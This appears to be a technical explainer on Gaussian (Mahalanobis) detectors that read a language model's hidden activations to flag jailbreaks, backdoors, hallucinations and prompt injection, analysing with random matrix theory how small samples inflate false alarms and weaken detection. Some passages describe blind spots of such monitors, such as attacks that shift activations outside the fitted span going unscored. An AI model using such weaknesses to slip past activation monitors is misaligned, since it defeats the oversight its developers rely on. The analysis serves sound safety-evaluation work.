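# When class-conditional Gaussian detectors in activation space are statistically trustworthy

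## Gaussian detectors on a language model's hidden activations

A class-conditional Gaussian detector uses a neural network's internal activations to flag unusual inputs. It models the activations for each known class of input, such as safe or unsafe prompts, as a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, and flags a new input whose activations lie too far from the centres of those distributions. Researchers have built such detectors for large language models to catch jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), false statements in a model's answers, backdoors that an attacker planted during training, and hostile instructions in documents the model reads. Fitting one takes a set of example inputs and some linear algebra, and scoring an input takes little compute compared with running the model. It is much less clear that the fitted distribution is reliable, because it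 can contain millions of parameters estimated from only a few hundred examples.

### Activations, layers and the hidden dimension

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector of d numbers. Each layer in turn updates these vectors using the surrounding text. The number d, called the hidden dimension, is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters and 32 layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, or an average of such vectors.

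Every token has an activation at every layer, so a detector's builder must choose a layer and which tokens to use, and practice varies. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a filter for jailbreak prompts, averages activations over all tokens of the prompt at the second-to-last layer of a small GPT-2. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token of the model's response at a middle or later layer.

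A classifier that reads activations is usually called a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a baseline probe that is a logistic regression on labelled activations from one layer. At d = 4,096, this probe has 4,096 weights and an intercept, which define a boundary between two classes. A Gaussian detector models the distribution of each class, so it can also flag an input that resembles none of them, but it requires a covariance matrix.

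### Fitting the detector and scoring an input

Take the simplest case, a detector that knows only harmless inputs. The developer runs n harmless prompts through the model, records one activation for each, and averages them into a mean vector μ. The next step is the sample covariance

S = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

a table of d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and every other entry records how two coordinates vary together. S is an estimate of the true covariance Σ, which nobody observes. The developer then inverts S and scores a new activation x by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

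D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ).

The formula is easier to read along the eigenvectors of S, the perpendicular directions in which the sampled activations vary independently. Let aⱼ be the distance between x and μ along direction j, and let lⱼ be the matching eigenvalue of S, which is the sample variance in that direction. Then D² is the sum of aⱼ²/lⱼ over all d directions. Suppose harmless activations have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A new activation one unit from the mean scores 0.25 if it is displaced along the first direction and 100 if it is displaced along the second. Directions with small eigenvalues therefore dominate the score, and an error in estimating one of those eigenvalues directly changes the score.

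The last step is to set a threshold. The detector flags every input whose D² exceeds it, and the share of harmless inputs flagged is the false alarm rate, for which the developer sets a target α. If harmless activations were exactly Gaussian and μ and Σ were known, D² would follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and the developer could look up the threshold in a table. Yang and colleagues instead use the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the training examples' scores. A more careful method holds out a calibration set of m harmless examples and uses them only to set the threshold.

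With two or more classes, each class has its own mean. The developer can estimate a separate covariance for each class, or one pooled covariance from every example's deviation from its own class mean.

### One distance, several scores

The one-class score uses only D² from the harmless mean. Chen and colleagues use it as a baseline. Fitting it requires no harmful examples, which is useful when new attacks differ from earlier ones. However, it doesn't distinguish between kinds of unusual input, so an unusual harmless request can score as high as an attack.

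AdaptiveGuard fits a safe mean and an unsafe mean with a pooled covariance, computes a prompt's distance to each mean, and uses the smaller distance as the score. The score is meant to detect prompts that resemble neither class. An ordinary unsafe prompt scores low because it is near the unsafe mean, so the network's own safe/unsafe classifier has to catch it.

This minimum is the original form of the method, which came from work on image classifiers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted one mean per image class and a pooled covariance to the features of a trained network. They justified the assumption of Gaussian classes with a common covariance by showing that it implies class probabilities of exactly the form that a network's final softmax layer computes. Many non-Gaussian distributions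 lead to the same softmax, so the argument makes the assumption plausible but doesn't establish it.

Lee and colleagues got strong results, but the distance was only part of the reason. They used CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data and house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the outliers, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The distance alone rejected 54.5% of the outliers, compared with 86.6% for ODIN, the best earlier method. Their detector reached 96.4% after they added a small perturbation to each input and combined the distances from several layers with learned weights. They also had plenty of data for the number of dimensions. The last layer of their 34-layer network has 512 features and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which gives about a hundred examples per dimension.

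A developer with examples of both classes can use the difference between two distances instead. With a pooled covariance the quadratic terms cancel:

D²_safe(x) − D²_unsafe(x) = 2 (μ_unsafe − μ_safe)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − ½(μ_safe + μ_unsafe)).

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Like logistic regression, the detector projects x onto a single direction and compares the result with a threshold, but it gets the direction by inverting S. How well any such detector can work depends on the distance Δ between the class means, where Δ² = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_unsafe − μ_safe), computed from the true means and the true covariance. If each class keeps its own covariance, the quadratic terms remain, the boundary is curved, and the method is quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA). The full likelihood comparison then also contains the logarithms of the two covariance determinants, but these are the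 same for every input, so the threshold can include them.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) proposed a relative distance. It subtracts D²₀, the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class, from the distance to each class, then takes the minimum over classes. Up to constants, this is a likelihood ratio between "belongs to this class" and "belongs to the data in general". The paper's motivation is that D² adds up all d directions, while an outlier that closely resembles the familiar data may differ in only a few.

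With a network trained on the CIFAR-100 image classes and CIFAR-10 images as outliers, they found that the outliers differed from familiar images in the 120 directions of largest variance. The remaining directions added about the same amount to every score and obscured this difference. The relative distance raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%. (AUROC is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random familiar input; 50% is chance.) The gain was larger, from 75% to 92%, when they used a pre-trained BERT model to recognise requests outside a known set of user intents. It disappeared after they fine-tuned BERT on the task, and both versions then reached about 98%. By contrast, Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, report that attacks show up most clearly in the low-variance coordinates of the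 change from one layer to the next.

Some of the cancellation in the relative distance follows from algebra, and it limits what safety detectors can detect. The covariance of all the data equals the pooled covariance plus the scatter of the class means, which spans at most K − 1 directions for K classes. Subtracting the background distance removes everything outside those directions. A hundred image classes leave up to 99 directions, but two classes, safe and unsafe, leave only the LDA direction. A relative distance built on those two classes alone therefore cannot detect a prompt that is unusual in any other way, which the minimum over classes was meant to do. With a single class, the score is zero for every input unless the developer fits the background to a broader collection of text.

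### Eight million numbers

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. At d = 4,096, that is 8,390,656 entries, compared with 4,096 for a mean. QDA with two classes doubles the number of covariance entries because it fits a separate matrix for each class.

Each example supplies d numbers. It takes 2,049 examples before the data contain as many numbers as the covariance has unknowns, and 4,097 before S has an inverse at all, because the deviations of n examples from their own mean span at most n − 1 directions. Below that point S shows zero variance in some directions and D² divides by zero. Developers have several ways round this:

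- A ridge adds a small constant λ to every eigenvalue before the inversion.
- A pseudo-inverse inverts S only where the sample variance is above zero and gives every other direction no weight.
- Shrinkage replaces S by a weighted average of S and a simple, stable matrix, with weight ρ on the latter.
- A diagonal covariance drops all the entries off the diagonal and keeps d variances.

All four make the arithmetic work. None of them recovers information that the examples did not contain.

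The key quantity is the dimension ratio γ = d/n. In the classical theory of covariance estimation, d stays fixed as n grows, so γ goes to zero and S converges to Σ. The count n includes only independent examples, so a thousand tokens from one conversation add far fewer than a thousand to n, even though they give a thousand activations.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

AdaptiveGuard and the baseline of Chen and colleagues both invert a full covariance matrix. Other recent designs avoid this. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first projects activations onto 64 directions. PALE, the method in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues), keeps five components per class. Min and colleagues keep only the diagonal within each layer.

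| Detector | Task | d | n | γ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard (Yang and colleagues) | Unfamiliar jailbreak prompts | 768 (standard GPT-2 width) | 19,138 | 0.04 | Pooled over two classes, no correction |
| Mahalanobis baseline (Chen and colleagues) | Harmful content, toxic language, jailbreaks | 4,096 on three models, 1,536 to 2,880 on three others | about 165,000 | 0.025 at d = 4,096 | One class, ridge of 0.00001 |
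| TrajGuard (Liu and colleagues) | Jailbreaks during generation | 4,096 (standard width), cut to 64 | 8,000 benign, 10,000 malicious | 0.51 and 0.41 before the cut, under 0.01 after | Separate, with ridge |
| PALE (Li and colleagues) | Hallucinated answers | No figure in the method or settings, cut to 5 | No figure per class in the method or settings | Not computable | Separate, five components each |
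| Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (Min and colleagues) | Backdoors, jailbreaks, prompt injection | 4,096 on Llama-3-8B | 200 | 20.5 | Diagonal per layer, then shrinkage across layer scores |

The dimension ratios span almost three orders of magnitude. None of these five has the worst combination, a full covariance at a ratio near or above one, because the designers kept the full covariance only when they had plenty of examples and gave up most of it when examples were scarce. A safety team that used the full-covariance recipe with 2,000 prompts and a 4,096-dimensional model would be at γ ≈ 2, far outside the range tested in these five cases. The ratios in the table are also lower limits, since they count every example as independent. Chen and colleagues, for instance, pool school mathematics, coding problems and general instructions with a model's refusals of attacks, and refusals tend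 to resemble one another.

### What it would mean to trust one

Whether to trust such a detector depends on whether its false alarm rate matches the developer's claim, how much harmful input it catches at that rate, and whether refitting it on new examples would give the same detector. Doing well on one of these is only weak evidence of doing well on the others.

In high dimensions, a small error in the scores can greatly change the false alarm rate. At d = 4,096 the chi-squared distribution has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90, so the cut-off for a 1% false alarm rate is roughly 4,310, only 5% above the average harmless score. If estimation error inflates the scores of new harmless inputs by 5%, about half of those inputs will exceed the cut-off.

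AdaptiveGuard shows a milder gap between the nominal and actual false-alarm rates. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of training scores, so the nominal rate is 1%. Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,050 jailbreak prompts and 954 ordinary ones, and report 95.5% recall and 96.8% precision. Those figures imply about 33 false alarms among the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, where a 1% rate would give nine or ten. (An alarm here means that the prompt looks unfamiliar, and the ordinary prompts include unsafe ones in plain language.) The likely cause is that the threshold was set on prompts already used to fit both the covariance and the network, and such prompts score lower than new ones. The published figures don't separate the effects of the two fits.

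A false alarm rate is also specific to the population of inputs on which it was measured. Chen and colleagues tested one of their own detectors, which is not Gaussian, on two harmless datasets absent from its training data. At the threshold where it flagged 5% of familiar harmless inputs, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model.

Detection is a separate matter, and AUROC can flatter it. These are the results of Chen and colleagues for the Mahalanobis baseline, averaged over their three categories of unsafe input, with a supervised linear probe for comparison:

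| Model | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Caught at 5% false alarms, Mahalanobis | Caught at 5% false alarms, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 46% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 41% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 46% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 42% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 64% | 94% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 26% | 88% |

On Llama 3, the detector misses 59% of unsafe inputs despite an AUROC of 0.91. The probe had the advantage of labelled unsafe examples, but the baseline also depended on unsafe inputs, because Chen and colleagues chose its ridge by AUROC, which can't be computed without them. Too little data is probably not the main problem here, since γ is at most 0.025. On GPT-oss, a mixture of several Gaussians with diagonal covariances caught 73% of unsafe inputs, which suggests that a single Gaussian is the wrong shape for that model's activations. The 5% false-positive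 rate in the table is a point on the curve for the evaluation data, not the result of testing a fixed threshold, so the figures measure detection but don't show whether a threshold would hold false alarms to 5% on new data.

AdaptiveGuard had a much higher recall, 95.5%, on a different task. Its network had been trained on 17,176 jailbreak prompts with an extra objective that pushed them apart from ordinary text, and the test attacks, many of them in code or cipher, looked little like normal prompts.

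Whether a detector flags the same prompts after refitting gets the least attention. Two detectors fitted to different samples can have the same AUROC and still flag different prompts, because AUROC averages over inputs. A direct test would draw a second training sample, fit again, and count the inputs that the two detectors classify differently. Chen and colleagues report a spread of 0.000 in the baseline's AUROC over five random seeds. But a Mahalanobis fit has no random starting point, so this spread is relevant to refitting only if the seeds also redrew the examples. Even then, stability with 165,000 examples would not establish stability with 200.

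Changes to the model raise the same problem. Ren and colleagues tracked the plain distance while they trained a network on genetic sequences. Between steps 50,000 and 500,000, the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, while the detector's AUROC fell from 66% to 53%, barely above chance. A developer who updates the model has to refit the detector and cannot assume that the old detection figures still hold.

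## How small samples distort covariance eigenvalues

With a few thousand examples, the sample covariance S can be close to the true covariance Σ in every entry and still have eigenvalues far from those of Σ.

### Small errors add up

In the simplest case, Σ is the identity matrix, so every coordinate has variance 1, no two coordinates correlate, and all d eigenvalues equal 1. If the developer draws n = 8,192 Gaussian examples at d = 4,096, then γ = 0.5. Each off-diagonal entry of S should be 0, and its typical error is 1/√n, about 0.011. Fewer than a hundred of the 8.4 million distinct entries will be off by more than 0.05. Yet the eigenvalues of S range from about 0.086 to 2.91.

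The discrepancy comes from the number of entries. In any symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues and the squared entries have the same sum. The error matrix S − I has d² entries, each with a squared error of about 1/n, so this sum is about d²/n. Averaged over the d eigenvalues, the squared error is about d/n, which is γ. At γ = 0.5, the typical eigenvalue error is 0.71, more than sixty times the typical entry error.

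Classical statistics gives a much smaller error, but it assumes that d stays fixed while n grows, and it fails when the two are of similar size. El Karoui (2018), in *Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory*, quotes a 1963 result that a sample eigenvalue has a standard error of √(2/n) times its true size, or 1.6% in this example.

The errors go in both directions. The average eigenvalue equals the average diagonal entry of S, which is accurate, so if some eigenvalues are too large others must be too small. The leading eigenvector of S is the direction in which these particular examples happened to vary most, and part of that variation is luck. The last eigenvector is the direction in which they happened to vary least. *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) makes the distinction precise: along a sample eigenvector u, the sample variance is uᵀSu, but new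 data have variance uᵀΣu. The first number overstates the second for the leading directions and understates it for the trailing ones. (The directions are unreliable too. *Eigenvectors of some large sample covariance matrix ensembles* (2009) shows the leading one straying badly once n drops below about ten times d.)

Inverting the covariance makes underestimated variances much more harmful than overestimated ones, because an underestimate can raise a direction's weight in D² without limit, while an overestimate can at worst reduce it to zero. In the example, every direction should have weight 1, but the direction with sample variance 2.91 gets 0.34 and the one with 0.086 gets 11.7. A displacement along the second direction therefore adds 34 times as much to D² as an equal displacement along the first, although the true distribution is spherical.

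### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The spread is predictable. Marchenko and Pastur showed in 1967 that if Σ = I, and d and n grow together with d/n approaching γ, the histogram of the eigenvalues of S approaches a fixed curve. For γ ≤ 1 its density is

f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx), with a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)²,

and zero outside the interval from a to b. For γ > 1 the same formula describes the non-zero eigenvalues, and a share 1 − 1/γ of all eigenvalues is exactly zero. The activations needn't be Gaussian. In El Karoui's statement of the theorem it is enough that the examples are independent and that their coordinates are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment.

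Although the law is a limit, it is accurate at moderate sizes. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T2 in High Dimensions*, simulated 5,000 Gaussian examples in 1,000 dimensions and got a histogram close to the curve, which at that ratio runs from 0.31 to 2.09. For d = 4,096 the law gives these values, with every true eigenvalue equal to 1:

| Examples n | γ | Eigenvalues exactly zero | Range of the others |
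|---|---|---|---|
| 165,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.71 to 1.34 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.086 to 2.91 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | almost 0 to 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 2,097 | 0.19 to 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 3,097 | 1.05 to 9.1 |
| 200 | 20.5 | 3,897 | 12.4 to 30.5 |

The top row uses the largest sample size among the recent detectors, that of Chen and colleagues' Mahalanobis baseline. Even at that size, individual variance estimates could be off by up to a third. Getting every eigenvalue within 10% of its true value would take about 1.7 million independent examples.

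When n is well below d, all the non-zero eigenvalues are too large. The total variance of the examples is about 4,096 regardless of n, and with n = 1,000 it is spread over only 999 directions, so the average non-zero eigenvalue is 4.1.

### More dimensions than examples

At d = 4,096, 1,000 centered activations span only 999 dimensions, so S shows zero variance in the other 3,097. These zeros result from the shortage of data. *Reviving pseudo-inverses* (2024), which develops the theory of pseudo-inverses for such matrices, explicitly assumes that every population eigenvalue is above zero, so S is singular only because n < d.

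The pseudo-inverse confines the distance to the span. *High dimensionality* (2019) defends this as a sensible extension of Mahalanobis distance, since the covariance is invertible within that subspace. That may be reasonable for describing a fixed dataset, but a detector has to score new inputs. In the spherical example, a displacement in a random direction has on average 76% of its squared length outside the span, and the pseudo-inverse gives that part no weight. An attack that moved activations only in directions orthogonal to the span would therefore leave the distance unchanged.

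A developer can't detect this from the training scores. When n ≤ d and the examples are in general position, every training example has a D² of exactly n − 1, whatever the true covariance, so all 1,000 examples score 999. New harmless inputs score only about 323 on average in the spherical case, because the sample variances inside the span are too large. A detector with its threshold set at a high percentile of the training scores would therefore almost never raise an alarm.

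A tiny ridge has the opposite effect, because it hardly changes the score inside the span but gives every direction outside it a weight of 1/λ. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) states that as λ goes to zero, the distance approaches the pseudo-inverse value for points inside the span and infinity for all others. With λ = 0.00001, the value Chen and colleagues used on their much larger sample, each direction outside the span has a weight of 100,000. The training examples still score about 999, while a new harmless input scores around 310 million. The same training-percentile threshold would flag every new input, and the ranking of inputs would depend almost entirely on their Euclidean distance from the span.

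The smallest possible example shows how far the two choices can disagree. Let d = 2 with Σ = I, and let the only training examples be (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The mean is then (0, 0), and S has variance 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second. Three new inputs score as follows:

| Input | True D² | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 | 9 | 8.9 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 104 |
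| (1, 4) | 17 | 1 | 1,601 |

The pseudo-inverse ranks the inputs from top to bottom, and the ridge ranks them from bottom to top, but neither order is correct. A ridge of 1 would recover the true order, but the two training examples provide no evidence for choosing that value.

Collecting more examples can make the pseudo-inverse worse for a while. At n = 1,000 the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is about 1.05, but it falls almost to zero as n rises towards 4,096, so its inverse becomes very large. *On the Peaking Phenomenon of the Lasso in Model Selection* (2009) describes the resulting peak in error at n = d. Below that point, the pseudo-inverse zeroes some directions, which adds bias but avoids the large variance from inverting tiny eigenvalues.

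In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, Qu (2026) found an extreme case of the same problem in text classifiers built on language-model embeddings. Qu studied methods related to LDA that use one coefficient per training example, so n examples give n by n matrices. If all L classes have the same number of examples, the matrix of within-class variation has only two distinct eigenvalues, 0 and 1/L, and everything that distinguishes the classes lies in the directions with eigenvalue 0. The pseudo-inverse removes exactly those directions. With five examples from each of 77 kinds of banking query, Qu measured 77 zero eigenvalues and 308 equal nonzero ones. One method produced a matrix of zeros, and its accuracy varied with the number of processor threads.

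Qu first added a small ridge, then replaced it with the pseudo-inverse because three of the methods were returning identical accuracies. This is normal as a ridge shrinks toward zero, because the leading directions converge to those the pseudo-inverse deletes, along which all training examples of a class coincide. A ridge sized by cross-validation beat the best of the original methods in 45 of 48 settings. The problem was therefore the size of the ridge, which is a major modelling decision even when a developer treats it as a numerical detail.

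### Unequal eigenvalues

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The general Marchenko–Pastur equation covers this case. Given γ and the distribution of the population eigenvalues, it determines the distribution that the sample eigenvalues approach. Roughly, sampling spreads each population eigenvalue over an interval whose width depends on γ and all the other eigenvalues, and neighbouring intervals can merge. El Karoui warns that a sorted plot of the sample eigenvalues can look smooth whatever the structure of the true ones. A developer who sees a gradual decline in that plot therefore can't tell how much of it reflects the true eigenvalues.

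Whether a steep spectrum reduces the damage depends on how the developer uses S. If n exceeds d and the developer inverts S without correction, steepness makes no difference, because rescaling each population direction to unit variance turns Σ into the identity and transforms S to match without changing any D². The raw ratio d/n is then the right guide.

With a ridge, d/n alone no longer determines how much sampling error distorts the detector. Suppose that 100 directions have variance 1, the other 3,996 have variance 0.0001, and n = 1,000. The sample variances in the first group fall between about 0.47 and 1.73, roughly as they would with 100 dimensions and 1,000 examples. Those in the second group are very inaccurate, but a ridge of 0.01 is much larger than they are, so it gives all those directions nearly the same weight. The detector then behaves much like one with d/n = 0.1, although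 the actual ratio is 4.1. However, the weight in the second group is about 100 instead of the 10,000 that the true covariance would give, which makes the detector much less sensitive to small displacements in those directions.

Activation spectra usually decline without such a clean break. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the variances inside the feed-forward blocks, one of the two main components of each layer, as a power law, with the k-th largest proportional to k^(−α). In LLaMA-type models, α is about 1.1 to 1.3. With α = 1.2 and d = 4,096, about 560 directions hold 90% of the variance. The rest hold only 10%, but under the true Σ every direction contributes 1 on average to a harmless input's D², so they supply 86% of the score if the Mahalanobis distance is uncorrected.

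### Effective rank

Effective rank is an attempt to express the steepness of a spectrum as a number of dimensions. Let pⱼ be the share of the total variance along direction j. The effective rank is

exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ),

the exponential of the entropy of those shares. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains, it equals 1 when a single direction carries all the variance and d when all directions carry the same amount.

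Published effective ranks are hard to compare because researchers define them differently. Some compute the shares from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, so the spectrum looks flatter. Others use the participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, which is more sensitive to the largest eigenvalues. For the power law with α = 1.2, the participation ratio is about 16, and the effective rank is about 112 when computed from variances and about 2,600 when computed from singular values.

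This explains much of the disagreement between recent measurements. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used singular values and ten million activations from Llama-3.1-8B. After removing activations of extreme length, they found an effective rank of about 90% of d for the residual stream (the running vector that each layer updates) and about 60% for the outputs of the attention blocks. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, used the participation ratio on small 12-layer models with d = 768 and found about ten effective dimensions in the residual stream in the middle of the network and 70 or more at the last layer.

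A few extreme coordinates can dominate the effective rank. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-0.6B, where d = 1,024, a single direction carried 99.5% of the variance at layer 14, so the effective rank computed from variances was 1.06. Rescaling every token's activation to the same length raised it to 309. At the last layer, it was about 193 with or without rescaling. The covariance still had full numerical rank when estimated from about 31,000 tokens, so if a developer estimated it for the same model from 500 prompts and found hundreds of zero eigenvalues, those zeros would come from having too few examples.

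Dimensionality also depends on the layer and on where within it the activations are measured. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, counted how many principal components it takes to reconstruct the activations inside the feed-forward blocks to an average cosine similarity of 0.99. In 76% of 58 models, the count relative to the width was highest in the middle layers, where Oskin found the residual stream's dimensionality to be lowest. The results are compatible because Kim measured activations inside a block and Oskin measured the running total, but a developer can't use a figure from one place for the other. The low dimensionality also results from training, since a randomly initialised model needed a number of components equal to about 91% of the width.

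Small samples also distort effective rank. For spherical data the participation ratio of S is about d/(1 + γ), so at d = 4,096, 4,096 examples give 2,048, half the true value, and 1,000 examples give about 800. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports, from 4,096 tokens, that the updates a single Llama layer adds to the residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. Even pure noise would show some concentration at that ratio of dimensions to tokens, and neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the true number is probably higher.

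### The law as a noise baseline

Some hallucination detectors use the Marchenko–Pastur law without fitting a Gaussian. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) computes covariance eigenvalues from the activations of the most recent tokens across several layers and measures how far their spectrum is from the Marchenko–Pastur curve. A small recurrent network trained on labelled examples takes this distance as input, along with features such as the largest eigenvalues and the gaps between them. The idea is that activations lose structure during a hallucination, so their spectrum moves closer to that of noise. On a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the AUROC was 0.89 for detecting hallucinations and 0.92 for recognising legal questions as unfamiliar.

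This design uses the law as a reference point for a classifier. It doesn't invert the covariance, so small eigenvalues do no particular harm, and the classifier can learn from a distorted spectrum as long as the distortion is the same in training and in use. Ettori and colleagues justify the baseline by arguing that normalisation leaves activations only weakly correlated across dimensions. That is hard to reconcile with a layer in which one direction carries 99.5% of the variance, but a feature can separate two classes even if neither class follows the law. The good AUROC figures therefore don't show that the law describes activations accurately, and they provide no correction for the covariance in a Mahalanobis detector. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) uses the same baseline to compress networks by keeping the directions whose eigenvalues stand out from the noise.

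## False alarm rates that random matrix theory predicts

The textbook threshold for a Gaussian detector is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. D² follows this distribution when it is computed from the true μ and Σ. The developer has only estimates of both, and in high dimensions the estimation error can raise D² above the threshold for every harmless input.

### From chi-squared to F

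Suppose that harmless activations are exactly Gaussian, that n exceeds d, and that the developer scores a new harmless input with the fitted mean and covariance. The score then has a known distribution. It can be written as

D² = (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1) × A/B,

where A and B are independent chi-squared variables with d and n − d degrees of freedom. A is the squared distance that the true covariance would give, and the factor 1 + 1/n comes from the error in the mean. B comes from the error in S. If S were perfect, B would equal n − 1 and cancel. Its average is only n − d, because fitting a covariance in d dimensions uses up degrees of freedom, so the scores come out too large.

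A ratio of two chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom, follows an F distribution. Therefore

D² ~ (n² − 1)d / (n(n − d)) × F(d, n − d).

Factories use this law to monitor products with several measured properties, and *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, uses it to set the control limit for future items. The formula assumes that S has the divisor n − 1. Using n instead multiplies every score by n/(n − 1), which makes no practical difference here. The mean of D² is about d/(1 − γ) and its standard deviation is about √(2d)/(1 − γ)^(3/2). The law doesn't depend on the true covariance, so a developer can calculate the false alarm rate before collecting any data.

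With d = 4,096 and n = 8,192, the chi-squared cutoff for a 1% false alarm rate is about 4,309. New harmless inputs score 8,196 on average, with a standard deviation of about 256, so practically all of them exceed the cutoff.

More data helps slowly:

| Examples n (d = 4,096) | γ | Mean score of new harmless inputs | Share above the chi-squared cutoff | Correct 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 4,113 | 1.6% | 4,328 |
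| 165,000 | 0.025 | 4,200 | 12% | 4,422 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 4,551 | 99% | 4,802 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 8,196 | practically 100% | 8,810 |

If the activations were Gaussian and the threshold came from a chi-squared table, a detector with a nominal false alarm rate of 1% would have an actual rate of 99% when fitted on ten examples per dimension. The actual rate would still be 12% with the 165,000 examples used for the Mahalanobis baseline of Chen and colleagues.

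Estimation error raises the mean score by about γd = d²/n, while the standard deviation is only about √(2d). The shift is therefore about d^(3/2)/(√2 n) standard deviations, or 185,000/n at d = 4,096. To keep it below a tenth of a standard deviation, a developer needs about 1.85 million independent examples. Quadrupling the hidden dimension multiplies that number by eight.

Taking the cutoff from the chi-squared table causes much less error in low dimensions. At d = 64 and n = 1,000, the cutoff is 93.2 and the actual false alarm rate is about 3%. Much of the standard advice about Mahalanobis distance comes from problems of this size or smaller.

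The F law averages over training sets as well as new inputs, so it describes the training procedure rather than any one detector. This distinction hardly matters at d = 4,096 and n = 8,192, because the mean score of new inputs varies by only about 4 from one training set to the next. It matters more when n is barely above d. If n exceeds d by ten, B has only ten degrees of freedom, the average harmless score is about 2.1 million, and detectors from different training sets can differ greatly.

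### Scores on the training examples

Setting the threshold from the training scores instead of the chi-squared table also fails, because the mean and covariance used to compute those scores were estimated from the same examples. *The Distribution of Robust Distances* (Hardin and Rocke, 1999) explains that the fit adapts to random fluctuations in its own sample, which makes that sample's distances smaller.

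For Gaussian data with n above d + 1, a training score exactly follows (n − 1)²/n times a beta distribution with parameters d/2 and (n − d − 1)/2. Its mean is almost exactly d, and its standard deviation is about √(2d(1 − γ)), smaller than under the chi-squared law. Williams, Woodall and colleagues, in *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T2 Statistic*, credit this result to Wilks (1963) and to Gnanadesikan and Kettenring (1972).

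In the running example, training scores average 4,095.5 with a standard deviation of 64. Their 99th percentile is about 4,244, even lower than the chi-squared cutoff, while the scores of new harmless inputs centre on 8,196. A detector that uses this percentile as its threshold flags 1% of its training prompts and essentially all new prompts.

Checking the average training score won't reveal the problem. Cerioli, Farcomeni and Riani (2013) note in *Robust distances for outlier-free goodness-of-fit testing* that the n training scores always add up to (n − 1)d. The average therefore matches the textbook value whatever the data look like, so the match is not evidence of a good fit.

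Training scores also have a ceiling of (n − 1)²/n, as *High dimensionality* proves. Once d reaches n − 1 and the developer uses a pseudo-inverse, all training scores typically equal this ceiling. (The earlier figure of n − 1 assumed the divisor n in S.) The average score is d/(n − 1) of the ceiling, so the scores get squeezed together well before n falls to d. At γ = 0.5, the average is already about half the ceiling.

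The same paper tested five methods that other researchers had proposed for high-dimensional outlier detection, to see how far they had the same kind of failure. It simulated 500 Gaussian datasets modelled on a gene-expression study, each with a group of 40 samples and 2,000 variables, and set each method to a 2.5% false alarm rate. Each method should have flagged about one of the 40 samples. The median numbers flagged were 12, 4, 17, 2 and 2. The last two methods, which stayed close to the target, first reduced the data to a few principal components. With five variables instead of 2,000, the two worst methods also came close to the target.

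These laws give a rough prediction for AdaptiveGuard, the jailbreak filter whose threshold is the 99th percentile of its training scores. With 768 dimensions and 19,138 examples, an ideal one-class Gaussian detector would flag about 8% of new harmless inputs instead of 1%. The published results imply about 3.5%, so the laws correctly predict an increase but overestimate it. AdaptiveGuard takes the smaller of two distances, and real scores probably vary more than Gaussian ones, so the same inflation pushes fewer inputs over the threshold.

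### The leave-one-out identity

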